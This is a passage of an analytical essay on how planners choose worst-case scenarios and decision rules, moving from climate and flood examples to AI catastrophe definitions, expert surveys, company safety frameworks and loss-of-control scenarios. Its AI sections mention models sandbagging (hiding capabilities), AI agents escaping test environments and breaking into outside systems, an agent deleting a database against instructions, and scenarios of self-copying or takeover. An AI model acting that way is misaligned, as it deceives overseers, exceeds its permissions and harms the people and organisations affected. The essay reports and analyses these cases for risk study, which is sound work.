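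It can also be hard to establish that something is possible. All climate models contain assumptions that scientists know to be false, so an outcome that is possible in a model may be impossible on Earth. In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, Katzav still prefers to treat model results as possibilities rather than turn them into probabilities, because scientists usually cannot tell how a known error affects a forecast. He cites models from about 2010 that simulated a collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation this century only when researchers added about ten times as much fresh water as had probably caused past collapses.

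Corey Dethier, another philosopher, objects that every model simplifies and that a simplified model may still be the best one available. Katzav replies that the best available method can be too unreliable for important policy, particularly if the same results have other plausible interpretations. He also thinks scientists should sometimes rank possibilities by how remote they are. This is sensible, but ranking possibilities by remoteness is close to ranking them by likelihood.

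### When the argument itself may be wrong

When analysts rule a scenario out, or give it a tiny probability, they rely on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which discusses claims that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the event that the safety argument is sound. Then:

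P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

A safety report normally gives only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of disaster if the report's argument is right. Suppose that chance is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is one in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in 10 million to the overall chance of disaster, a hundred times the reported figure.

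The same reasoning applies to General Electric's estimate that a reactor shutdown would fail once in 400 trillion attempts. AEC staff thought one in 1,000 was more realistic. Even if the staff had only a one in a million chance of being right, the probability of failure would have been at least one in a billion, or 400,000 times General Electric's figure.

A probability of one in a billion is only credible if the argument behind it is almost certainly sound. A flaw in the argument doesn't show that the disaster is likely, since a safety report with an arithmetic error may still reach the right conclusion, and usually nobody knows the chance of disaster if the argument fails. A second, independent argument makes a very low probability more credible. If each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. The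 same caution applies to the cut-offs that engineers use for credible accidents, some of which are as low as one in 10 million a year.

### The dispute over RCP8.5

For over a decade, the best-known worst case in climate science was a scenario called RCP8.5, named for the 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre of the Earth's surface that it reaches by 2100. *The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues, 2019), an overview of scenario analysis, describes RCP8.5 as a world with no new climate policy, a growing population, slow technological progress and heavy use of fossil fuels. In this scenario, yearly carbon dioxide emissions roughly triple by 2100, and coal use rises about fivefold.

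In *On the death of RCP8.5*, a commentary from May 2026, Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain that RCP8.5 looked less far-fetched when modellers published it in 2011, because emissions had risen by 30% in a decade and clean energy was expensive. Even then, it was at about the 90th percentile of the available scenarios without climate policy. Modellers do not draw their scenarios at random from all possible futures, so this ranking doesn't mean that RCP8.5 had a 10% chance of being exceeded.

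Many people presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual", treating a scenario that resembled a maximum credible case as the most likely one. Hausfather and colleagues blame this partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

Critics attacked RCP8.5 on two grounds. Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned in 2017 whether the world has enough recoverable coal for it, which in Betz's terms was an attempt to falsify the scenario. Hausfather and Peters argued in 2020 that it was becoming less plausible every year, as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off. The climatologist Judith Curry also calls it implausible. In *What's The Worst Case?* (2024), she asks how to distinguish an implausible scenario from an improbable one, which she takes to mean one with a chance below 10%. She also warns that models driven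 by emissions scenarios leave some possibilities unexplored, and lists the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet among the possible surprises, so she doesn't conclude that the real worst case is mild.

Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 in 2020, pointing out that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had been within 1% of the scenario's and arguing that it remained useful for planning up to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on land-use emissions, which are very uncertain, and that fossil fuel emissions were falling below the scenario's path. The defenders' case was weaker for 2100 than for 2050, because emissions can follow a scenario for decades before diverging from it.

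The newest scenarios for climate models drop RCP8.5. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe seven scenarios for the next round of coordinated simulations in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They call the emission levels of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, implausible because of cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent trends. Their new "High" scenario assumes that governments roll back climate policies and has emissions "as high as plausible". "Medium" assumes that the policies of 2025 stay in place. After the emissions data came out on 1 September, Hausfather (2026) ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*.

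| | SSP5-8.5 (old) | High (new) | Medium (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO₂ emissions in 2100, billion tonnes a year | 126 | 55 | 34 |
| Total CO₂ emissions, 2024–2100, billion tonnes | about 7,600 | about 3,820 | about 2,810 |
| Median warming by 2100 | about 4.7°C | 3.3°C | 2.9°C |
| 5–95% range of warming | 3.5–6.2°C | 2.6–4.4°C | 2.2–3.9°C |

RCP8.5 gives 4.9°C of warming in this model. The new High scenario is about 1.6°C lower, but that difference does not measure progress in cutting emissions, because the world was probably never heading for RCP8.5. Hausfather attributes about 0.7°C of the gap between SSP5-8.5 and current policies to real progress.

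Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility "a subjective judgment" and attach no probabilities to their scenarios. They also assume that climate change does not damage the economies producing the emissions, so that other researchers can study that damage separately. This assumption matters most for the High scenario, where warming would disrupt growth most. Pielke, a longstanding critic of RCP8.5, notes that the team intends High for exploration, not as a reference case. If users respect that, they will avoid the mistake of treating it as a reference case, as people did with RCP8.5.

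Warming depends on how strongly the climate responds as well as on emissions, so the highest plausible emissions do not by themselves determine the highest plausible warming. At the top of its range, the High scenario reaches 4.4°C, not far below the central estimate for the old extreme scenario. The World Climate Research Programme's *cmip7 scenarios explainer* also warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100. Even the Medium scenario has a one in four chance of passing 4°C by 2150, according to Hausfather. The critics were right that RCP8.5 was poor as a forecast, but an engineer designing a sea wall to last 150 years could still have good reason to test it against 4°C or more.

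### Five rules for one decision

Once planners have listed the scenarios, they need a rule for deciding what to do. Suppose a town can build a flood barrier for $10 million. A great flood would cause $1,000 million of damage without the barrier and $200 million with it. An engineer then adds a scenario in which the barrier's gates jam shut during heavy rain and the trapped river causes $1,500 million of damage that would not have happened without the barrier. The table gives the total cost in millions of dollars.

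| | No flood | Great flood | Gates jam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Barrier | 10 | 210 | 1,510 |

The *expected value* rule has demanding premises. The list of outcomes must be complete, each outcome must have a probability, and a loss twice as large must be twice as bad. If all this holds, the town should choose the option with the lower average cost. Leave out the jammed gates for now. If the flood has a probability *p*, the barrier saves 800*p* on average and costs 10, so the town should build it when *p* is above 1.25%. If the gates jam with probability *q*, the condition becomes:

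800*p* > 10 + 1,500*q*

With a 5% chance of a flood, the barrier is worth building unless the gates have at least a 2% chance of jamming.

Under *maximin*, planners judge each option only by its worst outcome and pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so they need no probabilities. With two scenarios, the worst outcome is 210 with the barrier and 1,000 without it, so the town builds, even if the chance of a flood is one in a billion. If the jammed gates are also on the list, the worst outcome with the barrier is 1,510, so the town doesn't build, however unlikely the jam is. The economist John Harsanyi objected that someone who followed maximin could never cross a road.

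Under *Hurwicz's rule*, planners consider the best outcome as well. They choose a weight, *α*, between 0 and 1 to express their pessimism, and compare:

*α* × worst cost + (1 − *α*) × best cost

With two scenarios, this comes to 1,000*α* without the barrier and 10 + 200*α* with it. The town builds if *α* is above 1.25%, the same threshold as for the flood's probability. When each option has only two outcomes, the weight works like a probability in the calculation, although planners choose it to suit their temperament. Adding the jammed gates raises the barrier's figure to 10 + 1,500*α*, which is higher than 1,000*α* for every possible weight. Planners of any temperament would then decide against building, because the rule leaves out the $790 million that the barrier saves in a great flood.

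Under *minimax regret*, planners instead judge an option by its regret, which is how much worse it turns out than the best choice for the same scenario. They choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. The barrier has a regret of 10 if there is no flood and zero if there is one, while going without it has a regret of 790 in a flood, so the town should build. Adding the scenario in which the gates jam raises the barrier's maximum regret to 1,510, which reverses the answer again.

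Planners who use *robust decision making* look for an option that does acceptably well in many futures instead of the best option for any single future. *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* (Farber, 2022) describes how researchers at RAND, an American research institute, test each plan on hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They search the results for the conditions in which the plan fails, then redesign it and test it again.

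Suppose the town can tolerate a loss of $300 million. Neither option stays within that limit, so the engineers design a barrier with a manual release for the gates. It costs $40 million and is slightly leakier, so the total loss is $290 million in a great flood and $240 million if the gates jam. The loss never exceeds $300 million, and the new barrier also wins under maximin and minimax regret. The improvement comes from the new design, which the other rules gave nobody a reason to look for. However, if the gates almost never jam, the new barrier is better on average than no barrier only when the chance of a flood is above about 5.3%.

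Under four of the five rules, adding one scenario reversed the choice or could do so. Under maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret, the scenario's probability made no difference. In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, Betz credits the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson with the point that deciding what counts as possible matters as much as choosing the decision rule. Betz also describes a check that Hansson proposed. If someone opposes an option because it might lead to a disaster, planners should ask whether the alternative might lead to an equally bad one. At the town meeting, anyone who raised the great flood would also have to look for ways the barrier could go wrong.

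### Probabilities that planners use without admitting it

Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", to plan electricity supplies. It described the method as independent of probabilities, provided the cases covered a range of credible outcomes. Wheatcroft and colleagues call the evidence for the method weak. They argue that planners who leave out a scenario because it is unlikely have already judged its probability, and might as well make better use of that judgement. The town's engineer makes such a judgement when deciding whether to mention the gates. Wheatcroft and colleagues also think it odd to build a decision-maker's fear of embarrassment into the method.

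They also doubt a National Grid manager's remark about its energy scenarios: "We like to believe each scenario is equally plausible". A planner who hears this may well treat four scenarios as equally likely, although nobody has estimated their probabilities. If the analysts had written three versions of a green future and one of a fossil-fuelled future, the green future would seem three times as likely.

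But attaching probabilities to scenarios is also difficult, because no scenario is likely to happen exactly as written and a few scenarios rarely cover every outcome. Analysts can use broader categories, such as a high or low electricity price, but then have to decide which numbers to put in the model. Wheatcroft and colleagues suggest that analysts who cannot estimate probabilities could at least rank scenarios by plausibility. They also point out that models are often least reliable for unusual scenarios, the ones people most want to use them for.

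Some advocates of using scenarios concede that scenarios still lack a coherent theory. They want companies and governments to use them routinely anyway, because scenarios make people imagine events that a forecast based on past data would miss. This is a better argument for using scenarios to find risks than for using them to choose between options.

### When maximin is reasonable

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher, accepts that maximin is absurd as a general rule. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he adapts conditions from John Rawls under which it is reasonable:

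1. Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes they cannot accept.
4. The outcomes on the list are realistic.

The flood barrier meets Gardiner's conditions if the gates cannot jam, so the conditions support building it. Nobody knows the chance of a flood, the town gives up only $10 million by building, and a loss of $1,000 million would ruin it. If the gates could realistically jam, the conditions no longer hold. Maximin then favors not building, but this only guarantees that the town loses no more than $1,000 million, and the town cares a great deal about doing better than that. The conditions therefore don't support following maximin in this case, and the town would have to use another rule or find a better barrier.

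The fourth condition prevents people from arguing against any precaution by inventing a disaster it might cause. It also brings back the problem of plausibility, because someone has to decide which outcomes are realistic.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, because regulation creates risks as well as removing them. A ban on one pesticide may lead farmers to use a more dangerous one. He argued that people overlook this because they notice vivid risks and neglect others. He also argued that eliminating the worst case can cost too much, especially if the money could save more lives elsewhere.

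Sunstein has nevertheless proposed a precautionary principle for catastrophes, and Farber describes several versions of it. In the mildest, regulators must only consider very unlikely catastrophes. In a stronger version, they buy a margin of safety, as people buy insurance, and its size depends on its price. In the most aggressive, they identify the worst case and try to eliminate it, which Sunstein thinks is sometimes sensible. He has since endorsed maximin for some catastrophic risks, with safeguards against misuse. He and Gardiner still disagree, mostly about how often the conditions hold.

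### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists who prefer expected value have a problem of their own with extreme catastrophes. Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that, under certain assumptions, the expected value of protecting the future is infinite. He called this the dismal theorem. The argument has three premises:

1. An extra dollar is worth more to people who have less, and its value rises without limit as their consumption approaches zero.
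2. Scientists have limited data, so they are unsure how widely the possible climates are spread. This uncertainty gives the distribution of outcomes a heavy tail.
3. In that tail, the probability of ruin falls more slowly than the value of a dollar rises.

To see why the third premise matters, suppose that an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves. If each further halving is half as likely as the last, it adds twice as much to the dollar's expected value, so the total is infinite. If each is only a tenth as likely, it adds 40% as much as the last, so the total is finite. Climate change falls into the first case under Weitzman's assumptions. Taken literally, they mean that people today should give up almost all their consumption to keep their descendants' consumption from falling to zero.

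William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. One is that the value of a dollar has no upper limit, which implies that people would pay any price to remove even the smallest chance of extinction, but nobody behaves like that. Society can also learn as the climate warms and change its policies before the worst happens. Robert Pindyck added that once economists put a limit on the value of a dollar, a distribution with a thin tail can justify as much spending as one with a heavy tail. The theorem's argument for spending would apply to nuclear war and pandemics too, and a society cannot spend nearly all its income on each of them.

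Weitzman did not take the infinity literally either. He accepted that there must be some limit on how bad an outcome can be, but noted that the answer depends heavily on that limit, about which economists know very little. Analysts face a similar difficulty when they cap the severity of pandemics. Nordhaus himself wants society to pay an insurance premium against climatic tipping points, although, as Farber notes, he admits that it is hard to say how large it should be.

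### Farber's proposal for American regulators

Daniel Farber, an American legal scholar, has tried to turn these ideas into instructions for officials. Federal agencies have to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations, following Circular A-4 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. In the 2003 version, the office told agencies to present a range of plausible scenarios when they could not estimate probabilities, but it did not explain how to write the scenarios or what to do with the results. Farber worries that officials therefore give little attention in their analysis to catastrophes, including unprecedented ones such as runaway AI.

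He recommends several tools and is most enthusiastic about a version of Hurwicz's rule that economists call α-maxmin. Officials would answer three questions:

- What is the best outcome plausible enough to consider?
- What is the worst outcome worth considering?
- How optimistic or pessimistic should we be in balancing them?

In one of Farber's examples, two models of the same decision predict expected harms of $1 billion and $10 billion, and nobody knows which is right. If officials give the worse model a weight of *α* and ignore risk aversion within each model, the harm counts as 1 + 9*α* billion dollars. A regulation that cost $3 billion and prevented all the harm would be worth its cost if *α* were above about 22%.

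Critics might ask why the weight should express pessimism instead of a best guess about which model is right. Farber discusses a well-known experiment with two urns, one holding half red balls and half blue, the other holding the two colours in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins, which is inconsistent with any single estimate of the second urn's contents. Farber thinks this aversion to unknown odds can be reasonable outside the laboratory. If two models disagree completely, scientists may not understand the situation, and the truth could be something neither model includes, as if the second urn also held green balls.

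A major advantage of α-maxmin is that the value judgement is visible. An elected official can defend a weight of 30% in public, and a journalist can work out what the decision would have been at 20%. But there is no correct weight, and an official who wants a particular result can choose the weight, the worst case or the best case to get it. Farber suggests that agencies standardise their scenarios where they can, as climate scientists do, so that outsiders can compare regulations. He also accepts that no single method suits every decision, and asks agencies to explain which one they chose and why.

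Farber wanted to use the 1986 environmental regulation on unlikely catastrophes as the basis for the new guidance. The Council on Environmental Quality has since rescinded that regulation. The Office of Management and Budget issued a new Circular A-4 in November 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to bring back the 2003 version.

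## How AI catastrophe scenarios are chosen

Farber worries that officials neglect catastrophes such as runaway AI. To analyse such a catastrophe, officials first need a scenario. Lawmakers influence which scenarios are chosen by defining how much harm counts as a catastrophe. AI companies decide which dangers to test their models for, and researchers collect scenarios from published work or ask experts to rate a list of them. Most of them select scenarios by severity, or by how clearly they can describe the harm, and estimate probabilities later or not at all.

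### Legal definitions of catastrophe

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that develop the most advanced AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour by the model:

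- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

These conditions limit which scenarios count, much as EPA's single-vessel rule does for chemical plants. If a model gave bad medical advice to millions of people and hundreds of them died one by one, the deaths would fall outside the definition.

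New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 covered harm to at least 100 people, but they later amended it to follow California's definition, including its threshold of 50 people.

Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They must then examine four "systemic risks" (cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) and look for others. For each risk, they must write scenarios, model the steps that lead to harm, and estimate its probability and severity, but the code sets no threshold number of deaths. These requirements are close to Kaplan and Garrick's triplets of scenario, probability and damage.

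Researchers usually set a much higher threshold for catastrophe than lawmakers do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent survey of experts on AI risks, defines "catastrophic" as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. An earlier forecasting tournament set the threshold at a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million deaths. Philosophers use a still more extreme category, "existential catastrophe", for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential through extinction or a collapse from which people never recover.

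| Definition | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | More than 50 killed or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million killed | More than $100 billion |
| Forecasting tournament | More than about 800 million killed | None stated |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction or permanent collapse | None stated |

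Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still give very different estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. The law's low figure suits its purpose, because a company that has to guard against an incident with 51 victims also has to guard against worse ones, but the same figure would be a poor guide for a government planning hospital beds.

The first two definitions also weigh financial damage against human harm differently. California's definition treats $1 billion of damage as equivalent to 50 casualties, or $20 million each. The survey's scale treats $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths, or $100,000 each. A disaster can therefore reach the survey's catastrophic level much more easily through financial damage than through deaths. Hurricane Maria came close in 2017, causing about $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico but killing far fewer than a million people.

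### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries, and 79% of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The list of risks came from an earlier review that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks into 24 categories.

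Each expert rated only the categories they knew about, so the number of raters per category ranged from 34 to 163. For each category, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected the harm to be by late 2030. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and companies take no further measures against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they take cost-effective ones. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five categories with the highest expected severity.

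| Category | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 categories had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, only five were above 10%, including unemployment and inequality as well as environmental harm. But every category stayed at 5% or more.

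These probabilities include the chance of a $100 billion loss, which is less than 0.1% of the world's yearly output, as well as the chance of a million deaths. The experts did not have to say which kind of harm they had in mind. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some AI risks already cost more than that each year. This suggests that experts could add up many small losses, whereas California's law requires the harm to come from a single incident. Losses from unemployment and environmental damage could plausibly total more than $100 billion without anything that most people would call a catastrophe.

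The probabilities for the categories cannot be combined as if the risks were independent, because they are related and some overlap heavily. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be 85%. But an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and competition is more a cause of other harms than a harm in itself. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe would occur.

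They also acknowledge that experts on a danger tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do, and that worried people may have been more willing to take part. Asking only specialists about each category could have strengthened both effects. The drop between the two columns is probably more informative than the values in either one, because the same people used the same scale for both. However, each expert had to imagine what "pragmatic" measures would be.

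The experts in the study estimated how likely and how severe the harm was for each category, rather than for scenarios in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, so two experts could give the same answer while thinking of entirely different events. The results may help a government decide which subjects to study first, but an emergency planner would still have to write the scenario.

### Testing a model without its safeguards

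Developers and government testers often measure what a model could do if its safeguards failed, which is the nearest equivalent in AI to a technical worst case. They may use a version trained not to refuse dangerous requests, or switch off the filters that normally block such requests, and then ask the model to help with a cyberattack or a weapon.

Removing dangerous material from a model's training data is a passive safeguard, like the wall around a tank, while filtering the model's answers is an active one. But removing the material is less dependable than a wall, because anyone with a copy of the model may be able to train it further and teach it what was left out.

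A model's abilities, unlike a tank's capacity, are not fully known, because testers see only those they manage to draw out. Better instructions or tools may reveal more, and the model might hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Later observations may therefore exceed the test result, just as they may exceed an estimate of probable maximum precipitation.

Like EPRI's swimming pool, a dangerous ability does not cause harm by itself. Someone has to want to use it, obtain whatever else is needed and reach a victim. Developers describe these steps in a threat model, which is their version of a credible worst case. In one of Meta's published scenarios, an AI system working without human help breaks into the network of a company that has installed every security update and requires more than a password to log in, then demands a ransom. Meta says it maps the causal pathways that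 could lead to each catastrophic outcome on its list, which is the engineers' test of a known mechanism.

A rule that scenarios must have a precedent also now excludes fewer AI scenarios, because in 2026 AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into outside organisations' computer systems.

Some safety engineers think that AI developers start identifying hazards too late. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that safety cases for advanced AI mostly explain why a finished model is safe to release, often because tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft engineers also test finished engines, for example by firing birds at them, but they call an engine safe mainly because of decisions made throughout its design. On this view, developers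 should list hazards before training a model and keep revising the list until they retire the model.

Choosing scenarios before training would change which ones teams study. Teams that start with a finished model tend to consider the dangers they already have tests for, while a team that starts before training can ask whether a planned design would make the model's reasoning harder to inspect, and what might follow from that. But nobody knows in advance exactly what a new model will be able to do, so an early list will be incomplete. Feakins and colleagues would answer that engineers keep revising the list for this reason.

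### How companies decide which risks to track

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

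Nine of the 12 companies each tracked two to four areas of risk, usually some combination of CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Most did not explain why they chose these areas and not others. None published probability or severity scores to show how it had ranked them. Only Meta and xAI described concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways, and almost no company had a process for finding previously unidentified kinds of risk.

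OpenAI and Meta came closest to a rule for selecting scenarios. A risk qualifies if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Net new" means that only the danger AI adds to an existing threat counts. The other conditions help engineers choose dangers they can test for, but they also exclude some. A slow concentration of economic power would be hard to measure, and because it would not be instantaneous, it could qualify only if it were irremediable. The experts in the Delphi study put power centralisation among their five most severe risks.

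Cohere left out risks from AI systems that act or copy themselves without human control, arguing that research on how likely these risks are lacks mature methods and often a clear theoretical threat model. TEPCO treated the tsunami assessment similarly. Weak evidence for a danger is a good reason to give it a low or uncertain probability, but Cohere's argument does not rule the danger out and leaves it, in Betz's terms, an undecided possibility.

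Stelling and colleagues scored only the commitments written in the frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it has committed to. They assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. They work for SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write another of the frameworks, G42's, and they took their criteria from an earlier SaferAI proposal. The precise percentages are therefore open to dispute. The absence of published probability and severity scores is easier to verify, because anyone can read the frameworks.

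### The Loss of Control Playbook

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) tried to choose scenarios systematically in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from Apollo Research. They wanted to find out what people mean by "loss of control", since official definitions vary. The EU's Code refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this could include an AI agent that deletes a company's database against instructions, which has already happened. The *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control".

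They began with 130 works by academics, think tanks and governments, and applied three filters:

1. The work had to contain a scenario, meaning either a detailed story or a detailed argument about how an AI system could cause a particular outcome.
2. The scenario had to fit at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Forty scenarios did.
3. The outcome had to be concrete enough to put a price on. Twelve were.

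They then estimated the loss from each scenario by finding a published estimate for a similar disaster or making a rough calculation of their own.

| Scenario | Estimated loss | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system copies itself and steals money | $3 billion | The original text says "billions" |
| An AI email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | Medical costs if 1% more American adults had an anxiety disorder |
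| AI systems running power grids cause blackouts | $2.3 trillion | 5–15% of American and EU electricity demand unmet for three months |
| A military AI system sets off a conflict with China | $5.5 trillion | Two estimates for a war over Taiwan |
| A security system locks Americans out of vital infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole country |
| An AI system helps terrorists to release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | The cost of Covid-19 |
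| People have to shut down an automated economy | $16.7 trillion | The fall in output during the Great Depression |
| A superintelligent AI system releases a deadly virus | $120 trillion | 25–35% of humanity killed, at $50,000 a life |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | The average of the world's total wealth and an older estimate based on lives |

Stix and colleagues call the four extinction scenarios "strict" loss of control. They call the other eight "bounded" because people could eventually contain them. They call events that cost less than about $1.4 billion "deviations", a threshold adapted from an American national risk assessment.

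The table can serve as a set of economic worst cases, but its estimates use methods too different for close comparison. The estimate for the terrorist attack counts lost output but puts no value on the lives lost, while the one for the superintelligent system's virus counts deaths and leaves out lost output. The older estimate for extinction is $600 trillion at $50,000 a life, which implies 12 billion deaths, but the virus estimate assumes a world population of 8 billion.

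The dollar value assigned to a life matters even more. American regulators typically use more than $10 million. At $10 million a life, a virus that killed 2 billion people would cost $20,000 trillion, or 37 times the table's figure for human extinction. If the analyst also used that value for extinction, it would still be the worst case, but the virus would go from about 50 times as costly as the blackouts to nearly 9,000 times.

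The comparison with hurricanes is also doubtful. Hurricane Maria's damage equalled 87% of Puerto Rico's yearly output, and Stix and colleagues apply the same percentage to the whole United States to get an upper limit of $25.4 trillion. But a hurricane destroys houses and power lines, which locking computers does not do. Stix and colleagues point out that some of their other figures are probably too low. They base the cost of shutting down an automated economy on a 15% fall in one year's output, although the original scenario describes decades of hardship.

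The third filter affected the results more than any single estimate. To pass it, a scenario usually had to resemble a disaster with a known cost, such as a blackout or a pandemic. The other 28 scenarios were excluded because nobody could price them, and they may include the dangers least like past disasters. Stix and colleagues left out the gradual disempowerment of humanity because it was too uncertain. They also conclude that small mishaps should not count as loss of control, partly because no scenario in the table costs less than $1.4 billion. That minimum is weak evidence, since people who write about future catastrophes have little reason to describe small mishaps such as a deleted database.

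Their graph plots severity against persistence, or how hard the harm is to stop. They use the same dollar estimate for both, so all the scenarios lie on a diagonal and the second axis adds no information. They also decline to estimate how likely any scenario is, so a government could not use the table to decide which deserves the most money.

### Assessing a future and assuming it

The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes between assessing whether a future is plausible and assuming it to work out what would follow. Both are legitimate, but they support different conclusions. Many AI threat models are conditional. They describe what could go wrong if, for example, AI agents ran the power grid and few people could overrule them.

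Suppose a researcher concludes that if AI agents ran the electricity grid, there would be a 20% chance of a disastrous blackout. If there is a 10% chance that AI agents will run the grid, this scenario adds only 2 percentage points to the overall chance of disaster. A reader who forgets the assumption will overstate the risk tenfold. The opposite mistake is to dismiss the threat model because its starting point is unlikely. An electricity company deciding whether to hand its grid over to AI agents needs the 20% figure, because handing it over would make the assumption true.

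*The Loss of Control Playbook* contains both conditional arguments and predictions. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough ability and access to cause a loss of control if they malfunction or pursue the wrong goals, and ask what would happen in that state. They also argue that society will probably reach this state unless governments and companies manage the pressures towards wider use of AI, and that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. These predictions need evidence about how people will use AI.

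The claim about "forever" is also weaker than it sounds, because nearly any disaster that remains possible will happen eventually. A planner needs to know whether it will take five years or five hundred.

### Does extinction outweigh everything else?

Some people object that there is no point in comparing these scenarios, because extinction is so much worse than anything else on the list that an analyst can ignore every scenario that leaves survivors. The objection is strongest when it counts future generations. Suppose humanity would otherwise have a million billion descendants. A one in a billion chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of a million lives, which would outweigh a disaster that was certain to kill 900,000 people.

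One reply is that the answer depends on what the analyst counts. The Playbook puts the dollar cost of extinction at 240 times that of the blackouts, so the blackouts contribute more expected harm if they are more than 240 times as likely. If the analyst counts only the 8 billion people alive today, a one in a billion chance of extinction represents eight expected deaths. The conclusion that nothing but extinction matters comes from counting a vast number of future people at full value, a moral judgement that many people reject. Weitzman's dismal theorem was similarly sensitive to how bad the worst outcome could be.

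Another reply is that nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to use them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg showed that the chance of an error in an argument can easily be larger than the probability the argument produces. The same reasoning can also support opposite conclusions, so Hansson's check on the alternative applies here too. A pause in AI development might prevent extinction by AI, or it might delay a technology that would prevent extinction by something else. At a probability of one in a billion, there may be no evidence of which effect is larger.

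A more practical reply is that planners should compare how much they could reduce each risk. If $10 million would halve the risk of a disastrous blackout, and nobody knows how to spend it to reduce the risk of extinction, the money is better spent on the blackout. The two risks may also be connected, because a smaller disaster can grow into a larger one. Some measures, such as a way to shut an AI system down quickly, help with both.

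These replies work only if extinction is very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues cite an estimate from a forecasting tournament that the chance of extinction from AI this century is roughly 3%. With 8 billion people alive, that is about 240 million expected deaths. Anyone who accepts a figure close to 3% therefore has a reason to put extinction first that doesn't depend on future generations or tiny probabilities. The dispute is then about the evidence for the probability, and analysts can make it easier to follow by reporting extinction separately from scenarios with survivors.

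### AI in the British risk register

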